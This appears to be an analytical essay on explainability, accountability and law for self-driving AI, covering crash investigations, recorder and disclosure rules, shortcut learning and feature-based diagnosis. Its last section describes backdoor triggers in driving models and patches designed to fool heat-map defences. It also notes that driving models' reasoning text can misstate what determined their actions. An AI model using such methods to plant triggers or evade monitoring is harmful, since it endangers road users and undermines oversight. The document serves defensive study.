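The Waymo case concerns repeated behaviour rather than a single crash. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo robotaxis during the 2025 school year. Waymo recalled its software and said it had finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025.

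Reports of violations continued, most of them from after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles to find out why the incidents continued and whether the recall had fixed the problem. The investigation was still at an early stage later that month.

The school district's records drew attention to the violations, not an explanation from the cars. The continuing reports are also a better test of the repair than a rerun like Uber's, which used a single crash, because a software change can fix the recorded cases engineers study and still fail with a different bus, street or angle of view.

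In at least one incident, a remote human operator may share responsibility. A robotaxi in Austin stopped behind a school bus, received help from an operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. To divide responsibility, investigators need to know what request the car sent, what the operator saw and answered, and whether the car could have rejected the answer. Ordinary communication logs could provide most of this information.

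An explanation of the model could be more useful for finding out why the fix failed. Waymo's system outputs named objects as well as a path, so engineers can check whether it detected the bus. If it did and the car passed anyway, they have to find out why the detection did not change the path. NHTSA can hold Waymo responsible for repeated violations before anyone knows the cause, but Waymo may struggle to prevent more violations without knowing it.

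### Whether accountability required an explainable model

None of the four cases depended on a heat map or a reasoning trace to establish who was responsible. In the Uber and Cruise cases, investigators could explain the crash from logs because engineers had divided each system into parts whose outputs people could understand. The outputs "bicycle, stationary" and "side impact" were wrong, but a person could recognize the errors and trace what the software did next.

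The cases therefore support the claim that accountability is helped when the system records intermediate results that people can understand and that actually determined what the car did. They count against the stronger claim that accountability requires an explanation of a neural network's internal workings. Recording such results is a form of interpretability, even though these companies may have chosen modular designs for other reasons.

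Companies can also be accountable for decisions made by people rather than models. Uber decided to use a single operator, and Cruise's staff decided how to brief regulators. Even if Uber's car had run on a network that nobody understood, the cabin video and staffing records would still have supported the NTSB's findings about supervision.

### When the log contains only images and a path

If an end-to-end model had driven the car in Tempe and saved only its sensor data and planned paths, investigators would know that Herzberg was within range of the sensors and that the car did not plan to avoid her in time. They could not tell from the log whether the model had failed to detect her, had detected her but predicted that she would stop, or had predicted that she would keep walking and still not slowed down.

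The difference matters when investigators ask whether the company could have foreseen the crash. If the model treated people differently away from crosswalks, investigators would check how many people away from crosswalks were in the training data and whether the company's engineers had tested for this. If the model failed to detect her in the dark, they would examine the company's night testing instead. They could not tell from the log alone which of these questions to pursue.

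Engineers could narrow the possible explanations by running counterfactual tests, in which they add a crosswalk, remove the bicycle or brighten the scene and then rerun the system. They would have to edit the lidar data to match the altered images.

The rerun must use the same model in the same state, so investigators need its learned weights, its settings, any memory carried over from earlier frames and the exact inputs. A newer version might brake for Herzberg, but that would not explain why the old one did not.

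Some models also draw their paths partly at random, as Alpamayo does. If the company saved the random numbers, engineers can reproduce the original path. Otherwise they have to run the scene many times. Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's paths would hit the pedestrian. The chance of seeing no such path in *N* independent reruns is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If *p*, the chance of hitting the pedestrian in each rerun, is 5%, the model will avoid her in all of ten reruns about 60% of the time, and in all of 60 reruns about 5% of the time. A company could truthfully report that its model avoided her in ten reruns, but this would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

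A driving VLA's log might contain a sentence such as "continuing because the road is clear". Investigators should check that sentence against other records, as they would the Uber operator's testimony, because the text may not reflect what determined the vehicle's path.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. They argued that investigators would need such a record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible.

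The Uber and Cruise investigations support them, since both relied on records of this kind. But someone still has to interpret the records. In a survey co-written with Jirotka, Omeiza and colleagues argue that technical proposals such as flight-style recorders need to connect to mechanisms that explain causes and effects in a form people can understand. An engineer's analysis of the record can provide this explanation for a crash investigator, as Exponent's did, and has the advantage that other experts can challenge it.

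It is hard to decide which internal information from an end-to-end model is relevant. Recording every number the network computes would take a lot of storage, and most of the numbers would mean nothing to an investigator. It would be more useful for the car to save the inputs, the planned paths and any random numbers used, while an independent body keeps a copy of each software version. Investigators could then reproduce the decision and calculate whatever internal values they needed.

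Who can read the recorded data matters as much as what it contains. Tesla said that data did not exist when it did, and Cruise had a full video but did not make sure that regulators understood what had happened. In both cases, a recorder that only the manufacturer can read would leave outsiders dependent on the company. The ethical black box would make companies more accountable if investigators could copy the data themselves, in a documented format, and the car kept a tamper-evident record of any deletion. Recordings of people in and around the car would also need privacy protection, so access should require a crash or a legal request.

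## What the law requires manufacturers to record, disclose and explain

Both the law and the recorder determine whether investigators can copy a car's data without the manufacturer's help. People often use "transparency" for several duties the law may impose on a manufacturer: to *record* data while the car drives, to *report* incidents to an authority, to *disclose* evidence to an injured person or an official, and to *explain* why the car did something. A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. Many governments now require carmakers to record, report and disclose, but almost none requires them to explain a particular decision.

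### Recording

The US federal standard for crash recorders specifies what a recorder must store if a carmaker fits one, but no federal rule requires carmakers to do so. California's vehicle code is stricter. It requires manufacturers to equip automated cars to save the automated system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and to keep that data for three years. The data show what the system could have detected, but the provision doesn't explicitly require a record of the software version, which engineers would also need to rerun the system on the data.

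Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have an event data recorder, which stores basic measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. In China, the mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, in force since January 2026, requires data recorders in automated cars. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers make data collection a condition of authorising a self-driving car.

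A common international standard is close. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, but the vote did not make them binding. One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for places that recognise one another's approvals of car models, including the EU, the UK and Japan. According to an official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't be in force before late January 2027.

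The other text, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that after a vote in favour, each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and notifies the forum if it decides that it can't. China's representative told a meeting in January that China's own regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

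Both texts require a recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction to the draft of Regulation 185 that requires camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Such images would have covered the whole sequence of errors by Uber's system in the Tempe crash, but would not have shown that the software classified Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle.

Draft guidance on the UN rules addresses recorders that only the manufacturer can read. In the wording GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether they are stored in the car or on a remote server. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). A standard interface would make the data easier to copy, but a crash victim would still need a legal right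 to them.

### Reporting

In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system or a level 2 driver-assistance system was running at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. They must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. An earlier version of the order allowed only one day if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. NHTSA changed the deadline after considering which reports had most informed its safety reviews.

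These reports contain what NHTSA calls "basic information", enough to identify crashes that warrant investigation but not to explain what caused them. The order also covers only crashes, so it misses dangerous behaviour that hasn't led to one, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Drivers' complaints, rather than crash reports, revealed phantom braking.

The UN rules are broader. Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposal for the guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, treats collisions as critical occurrences and failures to meet the driving requirements as a separate category. A manufacturer could therefore have to report that its car illegally passed a school bus, even when no child was near the road.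 In California, by contrast, police have been able since July 2026 to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and report data from cars in use. The rules still cover few cars because they allow only 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but lifted the limit only for cars that park themselves in a garage, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains.

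The UK Act is the toughest on companies that mislead regulators. It makes it a crime to give false safety information or to withhold safety information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Cruise played officials a video they couldn't see properly and didn't mention what it showed. Under a law like the UK's, a court might have to decide whether that counts as withholding information.

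### Disclosure and the presumption of defect

An injured person usually can't prove much without the manufacturer's records. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives claimants new rights to those records. It also makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, including software, without claimants having to prove carelessness.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new, until a correction published in May 2026 changed the date. Cars that reached the market earlier stay under the old 1985 directive, so the new rules will not cover most cars on European roads for years.

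Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian at night, and its end-to-end model has saved only images and planned paths. Her claim would go through these steps:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A witness and photographs of the scene might do.
2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the company present the evidence in an easily understandable form.
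3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
4. If the company discloses everything but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link between the defect and her injury, or both. She must first show that what she can't fully prove is at least likely.
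5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Complexity alone is therefore not enough for the presumption in step 4, and how much the presumption helps claimants will vary by country. German courts normally require evidence that convinces the judge, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes a real difference there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so it may help claimants little.

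The directive, as quoted by National Law Review, eases the claimant's burden because manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person". In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs had to hire an expert to recover data that Tesla said did not exist. Under the directive, a court would presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to disclose such data after a court order.

The directive would also have changed how much the manufacturer owed. The Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the blame on the driver. Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a manufacturer in Tesla's position could owe the whole loss and would then have to pursue the driver for his share. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone she is responsible for, can reduce the payment.

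### How opacity becomes the manufacturer's problem

A manufacturer can sometimes rebut the presumption without explaining its model at all. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 18 metres per second (about 40 mph) and a hard deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 23 metres. If the images show that the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, no braking system could have stopped the car in time, whatever the network computed.

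If she was in plain view for five seconds, the company will find it harder to defend itself. It could rerun the scene with changes, or produce evidence that the car handles similar scenes well. But if its engineers can't find out why the car kept going, the company will struggle to persuade a court that the car was not defective.

This changes a company's incentives. Suppose 100 pedestrians sue, and a defect caused 40 of the crashes. If the company's records are easy to interpret, it pays those 40 claims under either directive. If its system is opaque, victims can prove only 10 of the 40 under the old directive, so it pays 10. Under the new directive, courts presume a defect in 60 cases, including all 40 real ones, and the company rebuts 5 of the other 20, so it pays 55.

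| | Claims paid under the old rules | Claims paid under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Records that experts can interpret | 40 | 40 |
| Opaque system | 10 | 55 |

Using an opaque system spares this company 30 payments under the old rules but leads to 15 extra payments under the new ones. With different numbers, opacity could still save the company money, for instance if courts demanded strong evidence before accepting that a defect was likely. The directive also leaves the company free to build a more interpretable planner, test its cars more thoroughly, or keep the opaque system and pay the claims.

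One of the directive's defences might help manufacturers whose systems are opaque. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company could argue that no known method would have revealed a particular flaw in a large neural network. But the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw, not on what the company knew, and an ordinary road test might have exposed it even if no one could interpret the network. Member states can remove this defence for certain kinds of product.

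A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that probably arose after the product reached the market. It can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply one needed for safety.

### Why the AI Act mostly does not cover cars

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that took effect in stages from August 2024, has a reputation for making car software explainable. According to a World Economic Forum article, the Act and a Japanese initiative require "algorithmic transparency, human oversight and real-time decision logging", and these mechanisms ensure that AI behaviour is explainable, traceable and auditable. The article also promotes DEKRA, a company that sells testing and certification.

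Most of the European Union's AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose developers must manage risks, keep logs, inform users and allow human oversight, among other things (Articles 8 to 15). AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product can be high-risk, but *Annex I* divides the relevant product laws into two groups. The Act applies in full to products under Section A, such as medical devices, and hardly at all to products under Section B, which includes the vehicle-approval laws.

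Article 2(2) creates the exemption. Its original text applied only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 to high-risk systems in Section B products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, replaced that list with Article 6(1), a new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. These provisions classify systems, let member states permit real-world testing, amend other laws, and deal with transition and review. None requires a carmaker to log or explain a decision.

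Cars may eventually face these duties despite the exemption. The 2026 regulation's preamble describes Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act, and adds that sector laws will "in due course" incorporate matching requirements. Fernández Llorca and colleagues likewise write that the detailed vehicle rules must be amended to incorporate the high-risk requirements. The legal wording is looser. DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* reproduces the provision for motorcycles and similar vehicles, under which future rules on AI safety components must take the requirements "into account", leaving the European Commission room to adapt them.

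Future rules would also depend on what counts as a safety component. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that, in laws on machinery and lifts, the term means a part that the product could work without, such as an emergency stop. In an automated car, nearly every part that matters for safety is also necessary for driving. The 2026 regulation narrows the definition so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. Its preamble excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or automation.

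A planner would probably still qualify, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, but a screen that explains the planner's decisions to passengers might not. The driving software could then one day have to meet requirements that do not apply to its explanations.

Even the full high-risk duties do not require an explanation for each decision. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation only for decisions made with systems on a separate list, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

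### The GDPR and the "right to explanation"

People disagree about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles anyone affected by a self-driving car to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Other articles entitle that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in the preamble, which isn't binding by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued on these grounds in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to have a specific decision explained.

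That view has been hard to maintain since February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

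When a car brakes, it usually isn't making a decision about its passenger based on her personal data. A pedestrian has a stronger argument that Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because the car films her, predicts where she will walk and chooses a path, and a collision would affect her far more than losing a phone contract. But the car normally treats her as a moving object and does not identify her, so a court would have to extend Article 22 well beyond the credit and hiring decisions that the preamble gives as examples. If she won, she might learn the general principles by which the system used her data, but not which feature of the scene had kept the car from braking.

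The GDPR is more useful for obtaining records. It gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which can include cabin video and location history. It would also apply more naturally if an insurer used data from someone's car to refuse her cover automatically, because that is a decision about a known person, and she could demand an explanation.

### What aviation and medical regulators require

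The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots need during a flight. A pilot using a camera system to find the runway needs brief information in time to act on it, such as a warning that the system can't identify the runway reliably. A rule requiring cars to be "explainable" would be easier to enforce if it made the same distinction.

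In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical image analysis software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses images, so a company can't avoid FDA review by adding heat maps to its scan reader. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports that policy, since heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

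In 2024 the FDA also published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles encourage developers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance, limitations and known biases. They also encourage developers to explain the device's logic where that is available, which allows for devices that nobody can fully explain.

EU law will treat software that reads medical scans differently from a car's camera system. Medical devices are in Section A of the AI Act's annex, so high-risk devices will have to meet the Act's requirements directly from 2 August 2028. The Commission can relax a requirement where medical-device law already gives equal protection. For cars, the equivalent requirements depend on vehicle rules that the Commission has not yet written.

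### IEEE 7001 and levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE, comes closer than any of these laws to requiring systems to explain their behaviour. Alan Winfield, who had earlier proposed the ethical black box with Marina Jirotka, led the group that wrote it. The standard defines transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it. Unlike Omeiza and colleagues' definition of explanation, this definition excludes false information.

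The standard grades a system from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses in court. The scale for users is as follows.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Written information about how the system works and what to expect |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system just did |
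| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

A driving VLA could easily appear to reach level 3, because it can produce a sentence about any manoeuvre. Under the standard's definition, the sentence would count only if it were honest and related to the causes of the manoeuvre, which an assessor would have to establish with counterfactual tests. Level 4 is easier to check from outside. If the VLA predicts that the car would stop for a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing, the assessor can put a dummy there and check whether it stops.

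Because each group has its own scale, a regulator could adopt the standard without requiring every car to provide explanations to every group. A city that licenses robotaxis might require level 1 for passengers and a much higher level for accident investigators.

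## Using explanations to find faults and resist attacks

The engineers who build and repair a car's software matter most to the third promised benefit of explainability, which is making systems safer and harder to attack, but IEEE 7001 has no scale for them. An explanation helps these engineers if it leads them to a fault they would otherwise have missed or shows that someone has tampered with the system.

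### Shortcut learning

Many faults in vision systems come from relying on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. Ordinary tests often miss these faults because the test images come from the same sources as the training images, so the cues work there too.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), a preprint of a paper published in 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays in the same way as several recent systems. The 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 other images came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

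The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. This suggested why performance fell, since the style of these letters differed between the two sources.

The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. A letter in the style common among COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, which confirmed that the letters influenced the predictions, as the heat maps had suggested.

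The test on Spanish X-rays, not a heat map, first exposed the problem. But such tests can miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either one. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics.

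Engineers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one irrelevant cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a classifier can separate sick patients from healthy ones by that cue, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found both cues in a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three that medical professionals had curated. The method works only for cues that someone thought to check.

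### Planners that rely on the car's own motion

A planner can use a car's current motion as a shortcut because cars usually keep doing what they are already doing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a planner that used no camera, only the car's current speed, acceleration and yaw, plus a driving command. On nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, its paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. Two leading camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they also received the car's motion.

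About 74% of the nuScenes data shows cars driving straight ahead, which helps explain the result. When Li and colleagues also blanked out VAD's cameras, its perception module failed completely, but its planning barely got worse. When they set the car's speed to 100 metres per second instead, VAD planned wildly impractical paths. The camera-free planner's paths crossed the road's edge in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD, a weakness that the usual scores missed.

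Newer benchmarks are harder to pass this way, but some still don't require a planner to see the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which could reveal the road layout but not a pedestrian currently there. On NAVSIMv2, which scores short drives in simulated traffic, the planner scored 45.0 without cameras and 46.7 with them. On Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and begins with the car standing still, it scored 34.7 without cameras and 61.0 with them.

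Löwens and colleagues found that the planner did well on NAVSIM partly by driving cautiously, since a slower car meets fewer other road users in a four-second test. If a planner's NAVSIM score rises after a repair, engineers therefore need to check whether it avoids hazards better or just drives more slowly.

### A hazard that the model detects but does not brake for

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a fault in Alpamayo 1.5 by testing the model's internal state. This is the same driving VLA that Manalu and colleagues tested by editing its reasoning. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 58.1% of the model's paths entered the space the obstacle occupied.

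Such a failure has three possible causes, and each needs a different repair. The model may not have registered the obstacle. It may be unable to produce a path that brakes hard enough. Or it may have registered the obstacle and be able to produce such a path, but the obstacle information may have too little influence on the path.

To test the first, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal visual data whether an obstacle was present. It scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Although the data contained this information, the model planned a path into the obstacle in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. Some of these scenes may have left too little room to stop, so stronger evidence comes from a test in which the model kept replanning as it approached a stationary car placed 40 metres ahead. Adding the car raised front collisions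 from about one in four runs to four in five, although gentle braking, at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared, would have been enough to avoid it.

The researchers then removed the model's inputs one at a time. In 120 recordings of unusual events, removing the car's recent motion changed the distance it planned to drive about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. In a separate set of ordinary recordings, swapping the reasoning text had the smallest effect of any change. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways in simulation, the share of reasoning traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. An engineer who read those traces would have thought the model was responding properly.

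Based on this diagnosis, the researchers penalized paths that entered the obstacle's space. They applied the penalty while the model was generating a path, without retraining it. The share of paths entering that space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, which also showed that the model could brake. In 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle stopped ahead, collisions fell from 13 to none.

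These results depended on giving the software the obstacle's exact position, which a real car would have to estimate. At a separate set of simulated sites, Cercola and colleagues estimated the position from the model's internal data. The share of paths that entered the obstacle's space fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% using the exact position. They have not yet shown that the method recognises hazards reliably in scenes that look different from those they tested.

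### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers already had reason to suspect that planners relied on the car's speed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could reveal a shortcut that the tester did not suspect. To create such a shortcut, they gave the training images for one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The tasks were to read hand and knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds.

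To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it. They then compared the network's explanations with those of a network that had not learned any of the three shortcuts.

When the tag was in the image, heat maps usually highlighted it whether or not the network relied on it, which could lead an engineer to look for a fault that doesn't exist. They also handled blurred backgrounds poorly. And a heat map can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't contain one, so a tester has to know which images to examine.

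The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), for a network that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
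| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful of the network, but people rejected it only if they had been told about possible shortcuts and were shown how named concepts affected its output. Even then, someone had to have included the shortcut in the list of concepts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more optimistic finding, that explanations often contain substantial information about an unknown shortcut, but in forms people can't readily see. Software might be able to find it. An engineer who suspects that shadows make a car brake on an empty road could use a heat map to check, but she would need another method to discover a cause she hadn't thought of.

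### Splitting a network into features

A sparse autoencoder might help because nobody has to list the possible causes in advance. It is a small network that engineers train on the internal activations of a larger one. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things, such as wet roads and parked lorries. The autoencoder is meant to separate these into *features* that each stand for one thing.

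An engineer first runs the driving model on many scenes and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *x*. An encoder turns *x* into a list of feature strengths, *z*, most of which are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the active features' patterns, which are the columns of a matrix *D*. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises using many features, or strong ones.

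Suppose *x* is (4, 3) and the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can rebuild *x* exactly with the first two patterns, at strengths of 4 and 3, or with the third alone, at a strength of 5. The second term is 7λ with two patterns and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. If that feature is active whenever a vehicle is ahead, the engineer has found a candidate feature for "vehicle ahead".

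Many newer autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the *k* strongest features, setting the rest to zero. Two driving studies from 2026 did this, and both added a term to reactivate features that had stopped responding to any input.

An engineer names a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active, but the name is only a guess about what the feature represents. To test what the feature does, she changes its strength, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in the path it outputs.

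### Switching off three features

*Driving the Wrong Way* applied this method to GTRS, a planner that gives each candidate path separate scores for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. Features that were active behind another car influenced all of these scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The researchers suspect that the planner relies on a shortcut, since a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a red light. A planner with this shortcut might misjudge a red light on an empty road.

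They then set three other features to zero. One had a harmful influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. They chose the features for these measured effects rather than for what the features represented, so they made this repair without a full explanation. The table shows the results on NAVSIM, where higher scores are better.

| Measure | All features active | Three switched off |
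|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score was also higher than the 0.524 of the original planner, which had no autoencoder. The paper lists traffic-light compliance among its improvements, but that score was already almost perfect and rose by only 0.0002. Progress fell by 0.1, so part of the gain came from more cautious driving, which NAVSIM rewards.

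A result in the same paper weakens the case further. Inserting a larger autoencoder, with no features switched off, raised the overall score to 0.552, while other versions lowered it. The score is evidently sensitive to small disturbances inside the planner. Switching off random sets of three features could have tested this, but the paper reports no such test.

### Steering a planner through single features

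The other study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), built a planner that uses one camera and chooses among 50 candidate paths. The study's autoencoder has 384 features, of which 24 can be active at a time. Groups of features that tended to be active together indicated with 98.3% accuracy whether the car's route went left, right or straight on. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner receives the route as an input.

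The researchers also measured what made the features vary. The route and the car's past motion accounted for 67% of the variation without the image. The image accounted for 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The planner uses its camera, but an engineer can't assume that a given feature represents something visible.

To steer the planner, they increased one feature at a time and left the others unchanged. One feature consistently increased braking in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, and another shifted the path sideways. The braking feature belonged to a group that was most active when the car was driving fast and straight, so an engineer who named it after those scenes might not have guessed that it made the car brake.

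They also edited images, for example to turn a green light red or add a pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. If these features represented reasons to stop, increasing them should have increased braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to visual changes don't have a clear effect on braking.

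Finally, they used the features to help the planner choose among its candidate paths, which reduced its average error by 3.44%. Using raw activations instead reduced it by 2.74%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the autoencoder. The planner did not control a car in any of the study's tests, even in simulation.

An object's large influence on the model's path is not necessarily a fault. When Panda and colleagues erased objects from street scenes, the model's best path moved closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, and the size of an object's influence was almost unrelated to whether removing it helped. Feature strengths have the same limitation. An engineer can use them to choose what to test, but she still needs a standard of good driving to decide what to repair.

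### Detecting patches and hidden triggers

Attackers can exploit shortcuts or create them. An adversarial patch is a pattern that, when in view, makes a network give a wrong answer. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone plants during training, so that the network behaves normally until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. In 2024 Ni and colleagues showed that the trigger for a vision-language driving model could be an everyday object, such as a red balloon.

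*SentiNet*, by Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), uses Grad-CAM heat maps to detect both. It finds the region that most influenced the model's answer and pastes it into other images. If the model then gives many of those images the same answer as the first, the region is probably an attack. SentiNet also pastes in a harmless pattern to control for the effect of covering part of an image. The method avoids one of the problems that Adebayo and colleagues found, because the attack only works if the trigger is in the image. *Februus*, a 2020 defence by Doan and colleagues, also erases the suspicious region and fills the gap with plausible background.

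Both methods were designed for image classifiers and would need changes for driving. If SentiNet pasted a red traffic light into other road scenes, a good planner would stop in all of them, and the light would look like an attack. Erasing the most influential region could be worse, because that region might contain a pedestrian. A driving system would do better to respond to a suspected attack by slowing down or checking another sensor.

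Attackers can also adapt. In 2019 Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash made patches that fooled a network while Grad-CAM highlighted other parts of the image. A defence that relies on a heat map to find the patch would examine the wrong region.

### Explanations that someone has manipulated

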